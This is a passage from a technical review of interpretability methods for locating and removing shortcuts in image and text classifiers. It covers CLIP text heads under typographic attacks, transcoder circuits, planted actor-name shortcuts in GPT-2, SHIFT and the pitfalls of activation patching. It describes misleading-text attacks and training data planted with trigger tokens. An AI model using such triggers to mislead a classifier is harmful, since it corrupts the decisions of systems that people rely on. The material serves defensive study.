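Switching off the heads also damages the networks' useful ability to read text. On a test of reading words in photographs, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the network and the number of words to choose from. In the worst case for ViT-L, it dropped from about 66 to 35.5 per cent. Blurring destroys text too, but a user can turn the blurring off for a picture that needs to be read.

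The method also made a medical model more accurate on pictures with misleading text. WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, correctly classified 84.1 per cent of the pictures in one melanoma dataset, but only 62.1 per cent after Hufe and colleagues added misleading text. With the heads switched off, it reached 81.4 per cent on the altered pictures. Accuracy recovered far less on HAM10k, another skin dataset, where the text lowered it from 35.7 to 19.5 per cent and switching off the heads raised it only to 24.4 per cent.

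Hufe and colleagues also trained probes on a related X-ray model, where written words were easier to predict than in the skin model. They suggest the "R" markers in its training X-rays may explain this. DeGrave and colleagues showed that COVID-19 classifiers could rely on such markers, but a probe on its own shows only that the X-ray model represents text.

### Finding the heads without class labels

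The search in *Dyslexify* needs labelled pictures, and its ranking depends on attention. A head may attend to a patch with text and still pass on information other than the text. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore examine what each head passes on. They train a separate set of sparse features for every head in the last fifth of the network's layers and use two scores to decide which heads carry text.

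The first, the Clarity Score, measures how similar the pictures are that activate a feature. If $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are CLIP's vectors for those pictures, the score is their average similarity:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

A feature for ducks is active on pictures that look alike. A feature for lettering is active on product labels, book covers and watermarks, which have little else in common. In ViT-B/16, two lettering features scored 0.23 and 0.27 for how similar the pictures that activate them are, while two object features scored 0.70 and 0.72. The method selects heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

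The second score measures whether text patches strengthen a feature. Let $a_j$ be the attention to patch $j$ and $g_j$ the amount of the feature in that patch. The head passes on $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$. The gradient of $b$ with respect to the patch's attention score, before the head converts its scores into weights, is

$$a_j\,(g_j - b).$$

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch with text and one without. If the text patch contains 4 units of the feature and the other contains none, $b$ is 2, and the two gradients are 1 and −1. If both patches contain 2 units, both gradients are zero, although half of the attention still goes to the text. The score compares the positive gradients inside the text area with those outside it. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to random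 directions in each head's output, which avoids training any features.

In the label-free study, the class token attends to no patches in the selected heads, which is equivalent to $\alpha = 1$ in the earlier experiment. The table shows accuracy averaged over five networks. Defense-Prefix, the main older method, learns a token that goes in front of the written class descriptions. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT contain many photographs of objects with misleading notes. For Text-D, an image generator added signs, speech balloons and other text to ImageNet pictures.

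| Method | No added text | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

Liu and colleagues advertise an improvement of up to 46.9 per cent. That figure is in percentage points and comes from one network on one dataset. ViT-H/14 rose from 39.4 to 86.2 per cent on Disentangling, which has fewer than 200 pictures, and the 95 per cent interval for the gain is 39.4 to 54.4 points. The smallest gain with the Clarity Score was 6.4 points, for ViT-L/14 on PAINT, and its interval includes zero. Hufe and colleagues originally reported an average of 72.2 per cent on PAINT, slightly higher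 than either new result.

Performance on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 1.0 point with the Clarity Score, but by 3.3 points in the largest network. A gentler version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large for a picture without text. This cut the largest network's loss to 0.4 points but gave a smaller improvement on most attacks. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much of their ability to read text the models lost.

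As a control, they suppressed 20 random sets of heads in each network. The average effect on pictures with added text ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. The heads chosen using the Clarity Score beat the best random set in all five networks, though by only 0.2 points in the largest network.

The sparse features were not essential for locating the route. Liu and colleagues suppressed heads one at a time and tested how well different rankings predicted the measured effects. A ranking that used only gradients had a rank correlation of 0.65 with those effects in ViT-B/16, compared with 0.57 for the text attribution score and 0.71 for the Clarity Score. In ViT-H/14, the gradient ranking and the Clarity Score both had a correlation of 0.40.

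The experiments also show how hard it is to name what a head does. In ViT-B/16, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking as real words, so the "text" heads respond to the shapes of writing whether or not it makes sense. Plain and blank borders also produced a ranking that predicted the measured effects about as well as real words did, so some of those heads may respond to borders. In ViT-H/14, borders without writing gave much poorer rankings, so "text" is a better name for the heads in that network.

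A repeated hospital tag could make the Clarity Score unreliable. When Liu and colleagues added words from a set of only five to the scoring pictures, the score's correlation with the measured effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to 0.00 in ViT-H/14. The words affect CLIP's vectors, so pictures that share a word get similar vectors even if nothing else matches. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without captions, solved this problem in their tests.

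The results were weaker in chat models that accept pictures. Suppressing the selected heads in Gemma-3 12B raised the number of correct answers on the easiest set of attacked pictures from 1,605 to 1,636 out of 3,166, and suppressing random heads from the same layers worked about as well. Qwen3-VL 8B improved somewhat more, and InternVL3.5 8B did not improve. The clear result for text heads therefore applies to CLIP and may not extend to every model with a similar image encoder.

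### A circuit of named features

Hufe, Liu and their colleagues all started with text as the suspect. To name an unsuspected property, researchers need units that they can interpret one by one. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates all of a model's MLP blocks together. If $x^l$ is the input to the MLP block in layer $l$, the transcoder computes

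$$z^l = \phi\big(W^l_{\text{enc}}\,x^l\big), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W^{l' \to l}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{l'}.$$

The vector $z^l$ contains the strengths of the sparse features in that layer, and $\phi$ sets small values to zero. The second equation predicts the MLP block's output from the features in the same layer and all earlier layers.

Each feature $s$ has an output direction for every later layer, and each feature $t$ has an input direction. The raw weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$ measures how far these directions agree:

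$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W^{s,l}_{\text{dec}},\; W^{t}_{\text{enc}} \Big\rangle.$$

The sum runs over the layers between the two features. A raw weight can be large even if the features are almost never active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply it by the share of cases in which both are active:

$$\hat w_{s \to t} = P(a_s > 0,\; a_t > 0)\; w_{s \to t}.$$

An edge with a raw weight of 2 has a scaled weight of 0.6 if both its features are active in 30 per cent of cases. An edge with a raw weight of 5 has a scaled weight of 0.05 if both its features are active in only 1 per cent of cases.

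Chen and colleagues describe this circuit as independent of the input because it stays the same for every picture. It still depends on the pictures used to measure co-activation, so another dataset could give different edges for the same model.

In an ablation experiment on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues set the ten earlier features with the largest scaled weights to their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22. It fell only to 0.48 when they chose the ten features by raw weight, and to 0.50 when they chose by co-activation alone. When they replaced random features, accuracy was 0.66. The drops were smaller in the other two networks, from 0.70 to 0.44 in an ordinary ImageNet classifier and from 0.76 to 0.62 in DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2 that also learned without captions. The experiment shows that the circuit contains features that these models'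 accuracy depends on, but those features could be proper cues, shortcuts or a mixture.

### Graffiti and bird feeders

To find the shortcuts among them, Chen and colleagues use a two-step search:

1. Find a feature that strongly influences the score of the class, such as a "freight car" feature.
2. For every earlier feature, compare the weight of its edge to that feature with how often the two are active together on pictures of the class.

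The search labels a feature with a high weight as a shortcut if its co-activation is low and as causal if its co-activation is high. The class pictures come from ImageNet and two other collections to reduce the influence of any one biased dataset.

In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the search identified graffiti as a shortcut for "freight car" and bird feeders as a shortcut for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported both shortcuts in 2023, and the agreement is encouraging.

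The rule would also miss some shortcuts. If every "pre-puberty" X-ray from every available source carried the hospital tag, the tag would have a high weight and high co-activation, so the search would classify it as causal. Extra datasets help only if they contain pictures of the class without the cue. The search could also mistake a meaningless weight for a shortcut. It looks for features that keep a high weight despite low co-activation, but Chen and colleagues scale their edges because large raw weights between features that rarely act together may mean nothing. Their evidence for graffiti and bird feeders is the match with earlier work. Switching off each feature would be a better test.

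*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports such a test for the freight car and six other classes, also taken from the work of Neuhaus and colleagues. Its circuits consist of sparse features in the residual stream. If $m$ is the class score relative to the average score of all classes, the importance of the edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ is approximately

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

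where $u'$ is the median value of $u$ over the dataset. The search starts with the $k$ most important features in the last layer. It then moves back one layer at a time, and keeps the $k$ features with the strongest edges to those it has already chosen.

With $k = 3$, the last "freight car" feature depends on three features in the layer before: graffiti, containers and wheels. A heatmap would be less useful here because graffiti covers the side of the wagon, so heat there could mean that the model used either the graffiti or the shape of the container. The circuit separates the two, but it averages over positions, so it doesn't show where the graffiti is in the picture.

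For each class, the researchers examined the circuit for one picture containing the known shortcut, found the feature that represented the shortcut, and switched that feature off. They then measured how well the class score separated pictures of the real object from pictures with only the shortcut, such as graffiti without a freight car. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, which means that a shortcut-only picture outranked a real one about 10 per cent of the time, down from 15 per cent. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 0.849 to 0.848.

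SpuFix, the repair method of Neuhaus and colleagues, reached an AUC of 0.917 on the same test, but it analyses all the training pictures of a class. Coming close to that with one feature from one picture is a good result for circuits and direct evidence that the model relied on the features in question.

The evidence for the circuits' edges is weaker than the evidence for their features. Averaged across circuit sizes, the circuits in this classifier had a faithfulness of 94.1 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for random circuits. When the researchers disabled a circuit's features in one layer, its later features became 54.5 per cent weaker on average, compared with 35.6 per cent in random circuits. So the chosen features account for the output well, but much of the measured influence between layers also appears when the features are chosen at random.

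### Backgrounds in Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues also tried to remove a shortcut with their transcoder. They trained a final layer on top of CLIP to classify the birds in Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. They then built one circuit from training pictures with water backgrounds and another from pictures with land backgrounds, and disabled every feature that appeared in only one of the two. For example, if both circuits contain features for beaks and wings, but only the water circuit has one for waves and only the land circuit has one for trees, the method disables the wave and tree features.

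The method could disable some legitimate cues. Most of the training pictures with water backgrounds show waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit, and the method would then disable it too.

The table gives the accuracy for the two groups that Chen and colleagues report. SpLiCE describes CLIP's final vector as a mixture of words, and a person then removes the words related to land, such as "forest" and "bamboo". The sparse autoencoders had as many features as the transcoder, and Chen and colleagues selected their features in the same way.

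| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Sparse autoencoder, BatchTopK version | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active features disabled | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder circuit | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The 11.0 per cent advantage that Chen and colleagues claim is 11 percentage points on one group, 0.71 against 0.60. Disabling random features made performance on that group much worse, which suggests that the gain depends on choosing the right features.

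Chen and colleagues follow the SpLiCE evaluation in leaving out both groups with water backgrounds. This is a serious gap because the classifier has only two possible labels, so any change that makes it predict "waterbird" more often would improve the results for waterbirds on land. The small loss for landbirds on land shows that the classifier didn't start predicting "waterbird" indiscriminately, but landbirds on water are the group most likely to lose accuracy. Without that group's accuracy, nobody can tell whether waterbirds on land are still the worst group, or what the worst-group accuracy is after the repair.

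Another limitation of the transcoder is that it approximates the MLP blocks and reflects attention only indirectly. Hufe and colleagues found that attention heads carry information about written words to the class token, so a transcoder circuit might contain a feature for lettering and still miss much of the route that information takes.

### Was any of these shortcuts new?

In each of these studies, the researchers tested shortcuts that were already known. Hufe, Liu and their colleagues set out to suppress the effect of text. The Waterbirds repair needs training pictures sorted by background, so someone must already suspect the background. For the residual replacement circuits, the researchers chose classes and pictures because of a reported shortcut.

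The search by Chen and colleagues comes closest to finding a shortcut that nobody suspected beforehand. They believe their work is the first to attempt this without knowledge of the subject. SpRAy, a heatmap method developed for a similar purpose in 2019, found the padding around the aeroplane pictures. Heatmaps therefore have the better record so far of finding unsuspected shortcuts in image models.

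A stronger test of the transcoder search would be to apply it to classes nobody has checked, then edit each suspected cue out of real pictures to see whether the score changes. People would still have to decide which features are shortcuts, as they do with SHIFT, a repair method for text classifiers.

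## Do token heatmaps and circuits tell the same story in text classifiers?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, applied token heatmaps and circuit analysis to the same text classifiers, which the main image studies did not do. They planted actors' names in film reviews, and both methods picked out the names. Circuit analysis also showed how a name influenced the label, and switching off part of the circuit removed most of the name's effect. Token heatmaps vary greatly with the formula used to compute them, and even an accurate one doesn't show how words jointly affect the label.

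### From gradients to coloured words

A text model turns each token $i$ into a vector $x_i$. The gradient of the class score with respect to that vector is itself a vector, and a heatmap needs one number per token. Some methods take the length of the gradient vector, and others take the average of its entries. A third option, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient and the token's vector entry by entry and adds up the results:

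$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} z_c \cdot x_i .$$

Different ways of reducing a token's gradient to a single score can give opposite results. Suppose the gradient is (3, −3) and the token's vector is (2, 2). The gradient's length is about 4.2, but its average is 0, and gradient times input is 6 − 6 = 0. The same word could therefore be the brightest in the text when scored by length and completely dark when scored by either of the other two.

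Integrated Gradients works on text as it does on images, with token vectors in place of pixels. But text has no obvious equivalent of a black image to serve as the baseline, so developers use vectors of zeros, the token that pads short texts, or a placeholder for a missing word.

Other methods need no gradients. The simplest removes one token at a time and records the change in the score, which is the model's reliance on that token. LIME, a method from 2016, removes many random sets of tokens and looks for weights $w_i$ that reproduce the model's outputs as a sum:

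$$z_c \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i m_i .$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is still in the text and 0 if it is not. The weights become the heatmap.

### A rule about two words

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a "negative" score of 4 if "3" appears before "10", and 0 otherwise. A second classifier gives a score of 4 if both numbers appear in any order. In a review that contains "3 out of 10", removing either number lowers the score from 4 to 0 in both classifiers, so the two heatmaps are identical, with a 4 on each number. Swapping the numbers would distinguish the classifiers, because only the second would still give a score of 4.

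LIME has the same problem. If it weights the four versions of the review equally (both numbers, only one of them, or neither), the best linear fit has a coefficient of 2 for each number and a constant of −1. This predicts 3 when both numbers are present and 1 when only one is, although the true scores are 4 and 0. The true score is $4\,m_1 m_2$, where each $m$ is 1 if that number is present and 0 otherwise, and a heatmap with one score per word can't represent a product.

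Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite earlier studies in which real classifiers learned to largely ignore a review's text when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Token scores don't show how words combine in this way, so in their own experiment they test only whether a heatmap ranks the words of a planted rule highest.

### Three planted rules

The experiment used short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Bastings and colleagues enlarged each training set by 20 per cent with examples whose labels followed a planted rule. They tried three rules:

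- **Single token:** one invented token indicates each label.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens count only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two invented tokens appear together, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the second and third rules, they also put single tokens from the rule into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so a model couldn't succeed by reacting to either token alone.

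They tested BERT, which is a transformer, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. The models trained with planted rules labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new examples of the rule correctly, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent. This confirmed that the models trained with planted rules relied on the planted tokens.

The main measure was precision, which for a two-token rule is the share of the two highest-scoring tokens that belong to the rule. The table gives the results for the long film reviews. Integrated Gradients used a placeholder token as its baseline, and LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each review.

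| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

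Gradient length was the best method for BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token rules. Gradient times input did best on the LSTM's ordered pairs and worst on its tokens in context. All four methods found the LSTM's single token perfectly, so a test with only that rule would not have shown these differences.

A precision of 0.50 can mean that a method finds one token but ranks the other far down. In the Wikipedia comments, a reader using gradient length on the LSTM would have had to check 26 tokens on average to find both tokens in the in-context rule.

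Small changes in settings also affected precision. On BERT, averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. For ordered pairs in the short reviews, Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.71 with the placeholder as its baseline, 0.31 with zeros and 0.14 with the padding token.

Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT. Each of their results comes from a single training run, and they did not test whether people could work out a rule from the highlighted words. Gradient length also has no sign, so it doesn't show which label a word supports.

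*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer formulas it introduces beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. The test removed tokens from texts and measured the effect on a language model's predictions. It didn't involve planted shortcuts, so it doesn't show whether these formulas would find one.

### Actors' names as a shortcut

Invented tokens that always determine the label are an extreme case, so Eshuijs and colleagues used the names of real actors to create a weaker and more natural shortcut. In one version, they arbitrarily chose to put Morgan Freeman's name into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones. They shortened each review to two sentences and trained GPT-2 to answer "A" for negative or "B" for positive.

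They then tested each review with its original actor, with the name tied to positive reviews (the "positive name") and with the name tied to negative reviews (the "negative name"). The table shows accuracy, averaged over four models, when the planted names appeared in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews.

| Test reviews | Positive name | Original name | Negative name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
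| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones, or 33.1 on average. In Eshuijs and colleagues' other models, the average drop was 10.9 points when names appeared in 0.1 per cent of the training reviews and 71.6 points when they appeared in 1 per cent. Names also lowered accuracy when some of their training reviews had the wrong label. The drop was 19.2 points when 90 per cent had the expected label. At 80 per cent, the paper's chart shows a drop of 9.6 points, but its text gives 4.

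### The route from name to label

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the shortcut by path patching, a form of activation patching that controls which later components receive the replaced values. The clean inputs were 200 positive reviews containing the negative name. To make the corrupted inputs, they replaced that name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens.

Eshuijs and colleagues first used patching to find components that affect the answer directly. A few attention heads, which they call label heads, had the largest effects. These were in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers, and one in the final layer had the most effect. That head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed the answer more strongly towards a label.

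In the second round, Eshuijs and colleagues looked for components that influence the label heads and found mainly MLP blocks, especially the one in the first layer. They infer that early MLP blocks add information about the actor at the name's position, and that the label heads later carry it to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

To test this circuit, they ran the classifier on reviews containing random names but replaced the circuit's values with those from runs with the negative name. In positive reviews, the negative name itself lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the inserted values alone lowered it by 11.0. In negative reviews, the name raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and the inserted values raised it by 11.4. The circuit therefore accounts for more than half of the name's effect, but a substantial part must come through other parts of the model.

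Models trained with other names or frequencies showed the same general pattern, though it did not always involve the same heads. When the names were rarer in training, more components contributed. In those models, the most important head responded similarly to planted and random names, so the shortcut was harder to locate.

### A heatmap built from the circuit

Eshuijs and colleagues used the label heads to build a new kind of heatmap, head-based token attribution (HTA). Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's output $v$ has its own push towards one label:

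$$\mathrm{LD}(v) = v\cdot(u_A - u_B),$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the vectors that the model uses to score the answers "A" and "B". HTA selects the set $\mathcal H$ of heads with a large push in either direction and gives token $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i = \sum_{h \in \mathcal H} a_{h,i}\,\mathrm{LD}(x_{h,i}W_h).$$

Here $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to token $i$ from the last position, $x_{h,i}$ is the token's internal state just before that head's layer, and $W_h$ turns this state into what the head would pass on. Suppose a head gives an actor's name 0.6 of its attention and the word "dull" 0.1. If the name's information would push the answer towards "A" by 5 and that of "dull" would push it by 2, the name scores 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 and "dull" scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

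Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 positive reviews. They gave each review once with the negative name and once with a random name, and measured how well each method's scores separated the two versions. HTA and LIME had about the same AUC, and both beat Integrated Gradients. HTA did better than LIME on Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two versions' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A large gap helps a user who must set a threshold without knowing the shortcut. HTA also needs only one run of the model per review, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

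LIME, an ordinary heatmap method, could also tell the planted name from others, though with a smaller gap between the scores than HTA. The comparison doesn't show that HTA beats every ordinary heatmap, because it left out gradient length, the method that did best on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' experiment. The test also covered only the scores of names in known positions, and comparing those is easier than finding an unexpected word in a whole review.

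HTA gave some useful results on reviews without planted names. In one, it strongly highlighted the "10" in the rating "4/10", which LIME and Integrated Gradients hardly marked. In GPT-2, information can move only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model's state at "10" can include information about the "4". The highlight on "10" may therefore reflect the whole rating, much as a highlight on a bird can reflect the water around it. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a full stop could be highlighted merely because the model has gathered the sentence's meaning there.

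### Switching off the label heads

Disabling the label heads greatly reduced the effect of misleading names.

| Test reviews | Name in the review | Intact model | Label heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Negative name | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Positive name | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average accuracy loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6. Nearly all of the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the positive name, where accuracy was still 11.3 points lower than with the original name. Accuracy also fell by 8.3 to 13.9 points when the planted name matched the label, as one would expect if the model relied less on names.

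Disabling the heads barely changed accuracy on reviews with their original names, so the heads were not essential for judging reviews in general. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that later heads can sometimes take over from disabled ones. They did not test a simpler repair for this shortcut: anyone who knows that names are the problem could replace every name with a placeholder before giving the review to the model.

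### SHIFT

The experiments with invented tokens and actors' names began with a known shortcut. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for cases where nobody knows the shortcut beforehand. It has four steps:

1. Find the circuit of sparse features that accounts for the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
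3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still off.

The test used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The classifier was a single layer on top of Pythia-70M, the small language model from their grammar experiments.

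Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant and switched them off. Many of these responded to gendered pronouns or names. One was active on words associated with women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. The researchers kept features for nursing terms and for passages about science and academic life.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "match with gender" is the share of answers that would be right if the task were to predict gender, so 50 per cent means no connection between the answers and gender.

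| Classifier | Correct profession | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

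SHIFT removed almost all of the classifier's reliance on gender, and retraining brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. Choosing which features to remove by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them automatically using the balanced set's gender labels. Marks and colleagues had to abandon a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

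A token heatmap might have raised the same suspicion, since it could have highlighted "she" or a woman's first name, but Marks and colleagues did not make one for comparison. The features made it possible to repair the classifier without editing every gendered word out of the biographies.

### What the judge had to know

Marks and colleagues worked out what each feature represented by looking at the passages from a large general text collection where it was most active, and at the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. To do this, they didn't need gender labels or any biographies of male nurses and female professors.

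They also had to know what counts as proper evidence of someone's profession. This is easy to judge for nursing terms, but it would be harder for a feature for pregnancy and childbirth, which could indicate a midwife's work or a woman's private life. Deciding whether a chest tube counts as a shortcut requires the same judgement.

SHIFT doesn't require the judge to suspect a particular shortcut, but the judges in the experiment already knew about one. Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves, and they had built the training set so that gender predicted the label. A stricter test would give the features to people who know only that the task is to tell professors from nurses.

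### Replications and a disputed benchmark

Later work has repeated the profession test with other tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for the subject matter, and worst-group accuracy without retraining rose from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy comparable to SHIFT's on three language models, with much less computation.

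Yin and colleagues save computation by replacing patching with regression. They record the features' values on many texts and predict each later feature from the earlier ones, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. They describe the result as an outline of which features depend on which, not as a measurement of each connection's causal effect. This could be a problem when looking for shortcuts. In biographies where every nurse is a woman, features for gender and profession tend to occur together, and a regression may not show which of them a later feature depends on.

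Other researchers removed the human judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) let either a language model or a probe trained on gender labels choose the features. The probe makes the test automatic, but it works only if someone already knows the shortcut and has labelled it. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, adopted the idea as a score called spurious correlation removal (SCR):

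$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}} .$$

The three accuracies are for the repaired classifier, the original classifier, and a classifier trained without the shortcut. Marks and colleagues' figures for SHIFT before retraining would give a score of (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) concludes that researchers should not use SCR to evaluate autoencoders. When the test switched off 500 features, autoencoders scored lower the more they were trained. On artificial data with known correct features, better autoencoders tended to score lower when the test switched off many features. Even with ten features switched off, one standard autoencoder averaged 0.174, and the scores of two autoencoders would have to differ by about 0.03 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

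Chanin criticizes the use of SCR scores to rank autoencoders, but doesn't dispute the accuracies that Marks and colleagues measured. The criticism means that a higher SCR score is poor evidence that a newer autoencoder would make SHIFT work better.

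## How can circuit analysis miss or misdescribe a shortcut?

Activation patching measures the effect of a difference between two inputs, one clean and one corrupted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide for language model researchers, warns that a positive result only identifies activations that deal with this difference. The method therefore misses anything the two inputs share, which can include the shortcut.

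### What the corrupted picture still contains

For Vi-CD, Żukowska and colleagues deliberately chose corrupted pictures that lack the object but keep the background. The search therefore removes connections that carry only background cues, and the finished circuit describes how the model processes the object. The researchers present this as an advantage, and it does help someone studying how a model recognises zebras, but it also removes the evidence needed to tell whether the model relies on the savannah behind them.

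But the removed connections still carry values from the corrupted picture, which shows the savannah, so the background still adds to the score when the circuit is tested.

A circuit can pass as a complete account of a model even when it omits a channel that contributes half of the score. A third model, R, has the same beak and tint channels as models P and Q, but gives each a weight of 0.5. On the clean picture, both channel averages are 1, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Removing the beak but leaving the tint lowers the score to 0.5. A circuit that contains only the beak channel takes its beak value from the clean picture and its tint value from the corrupted one. The tint value is the same in both pictures, so the circuit's score is 1 and its faithfulness is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1.

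The table repeats the calculation for other corrupted pictures.

| Removed from the corrupted picture | Its score | Effect of patching beak channel | Effect of patching tint channel | Faithfulness, beak alone | Faithfulness, tint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tint | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Using a corrupted picture without the tint reverses the finding, so the tint channel looks like the whole mechanism and the beak channel looks irrelevant. Only the last row shows that the model uses both channels.

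Removing almost everything from a picture can put the network into a state that no photograph would produce, which is why Conmy and colleagues preferred corrupted inputs to zeros. Using a random photograph of something else instead avoids that problem, and that photograph will usually lack the shortcut too. But the resulting circuit would be larger, because it would include everything that distinguishes the two photographs, and somebody would still have to work out which parts respond to the tint.

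Vi-CD can detect some shortcuts. When the software removes a freight car, it also removes any graffiti on the car, so connections that carry information about the graffiti would differ between the two runs and could enter the circuit. But a hospital tag beside a hand would probably stay in both pictures if the software removed only the hand. Background cues may also affect the circuit somewhat, because the software fills the gap with more background and attention mixes information from the two regions.

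The circuit found in a language model also depends on how the input is corrupted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a sentence, swapping key words for similar ones and adding random noise to the token vectors. On the task of identifying which of two people received something, the two methods picked out different attention heads. All of these heads belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, but both methods missed much of it, including some of its most important heads, such as those that supply the name.

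*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that go into a faithfulness test and notes that earlier studies combined them in many different ways. A faithfulness of 0.9 therefore means little until the reader knows what the researchers replaced the missing parts with. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates each circuit together with its patching setting, which specifies what to replace and where the new values come from. The 2024 guide to patching recommends using several sets of corrupted inputs where necessary. For model R, a researcher could find both channels by combining the first two rows of the table, but only if they had thought of removing the tint.

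### When either cue is enough

Suppose a model gives "pre-puberty" a score of 4 if an X-ray shows the hospital tag, immature bones or both, and 0 otherwise. The clean X-ray shows both cues and the corrupted one shows neither. Patching the corrupted value of either detector alone into the clean run leaves the score at 4, because the other cue is enough. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), researchers often require every component of a circuit to change the output when it is ablated (removed or replaced). Both detectors would fail this test and be left out of the circuit.

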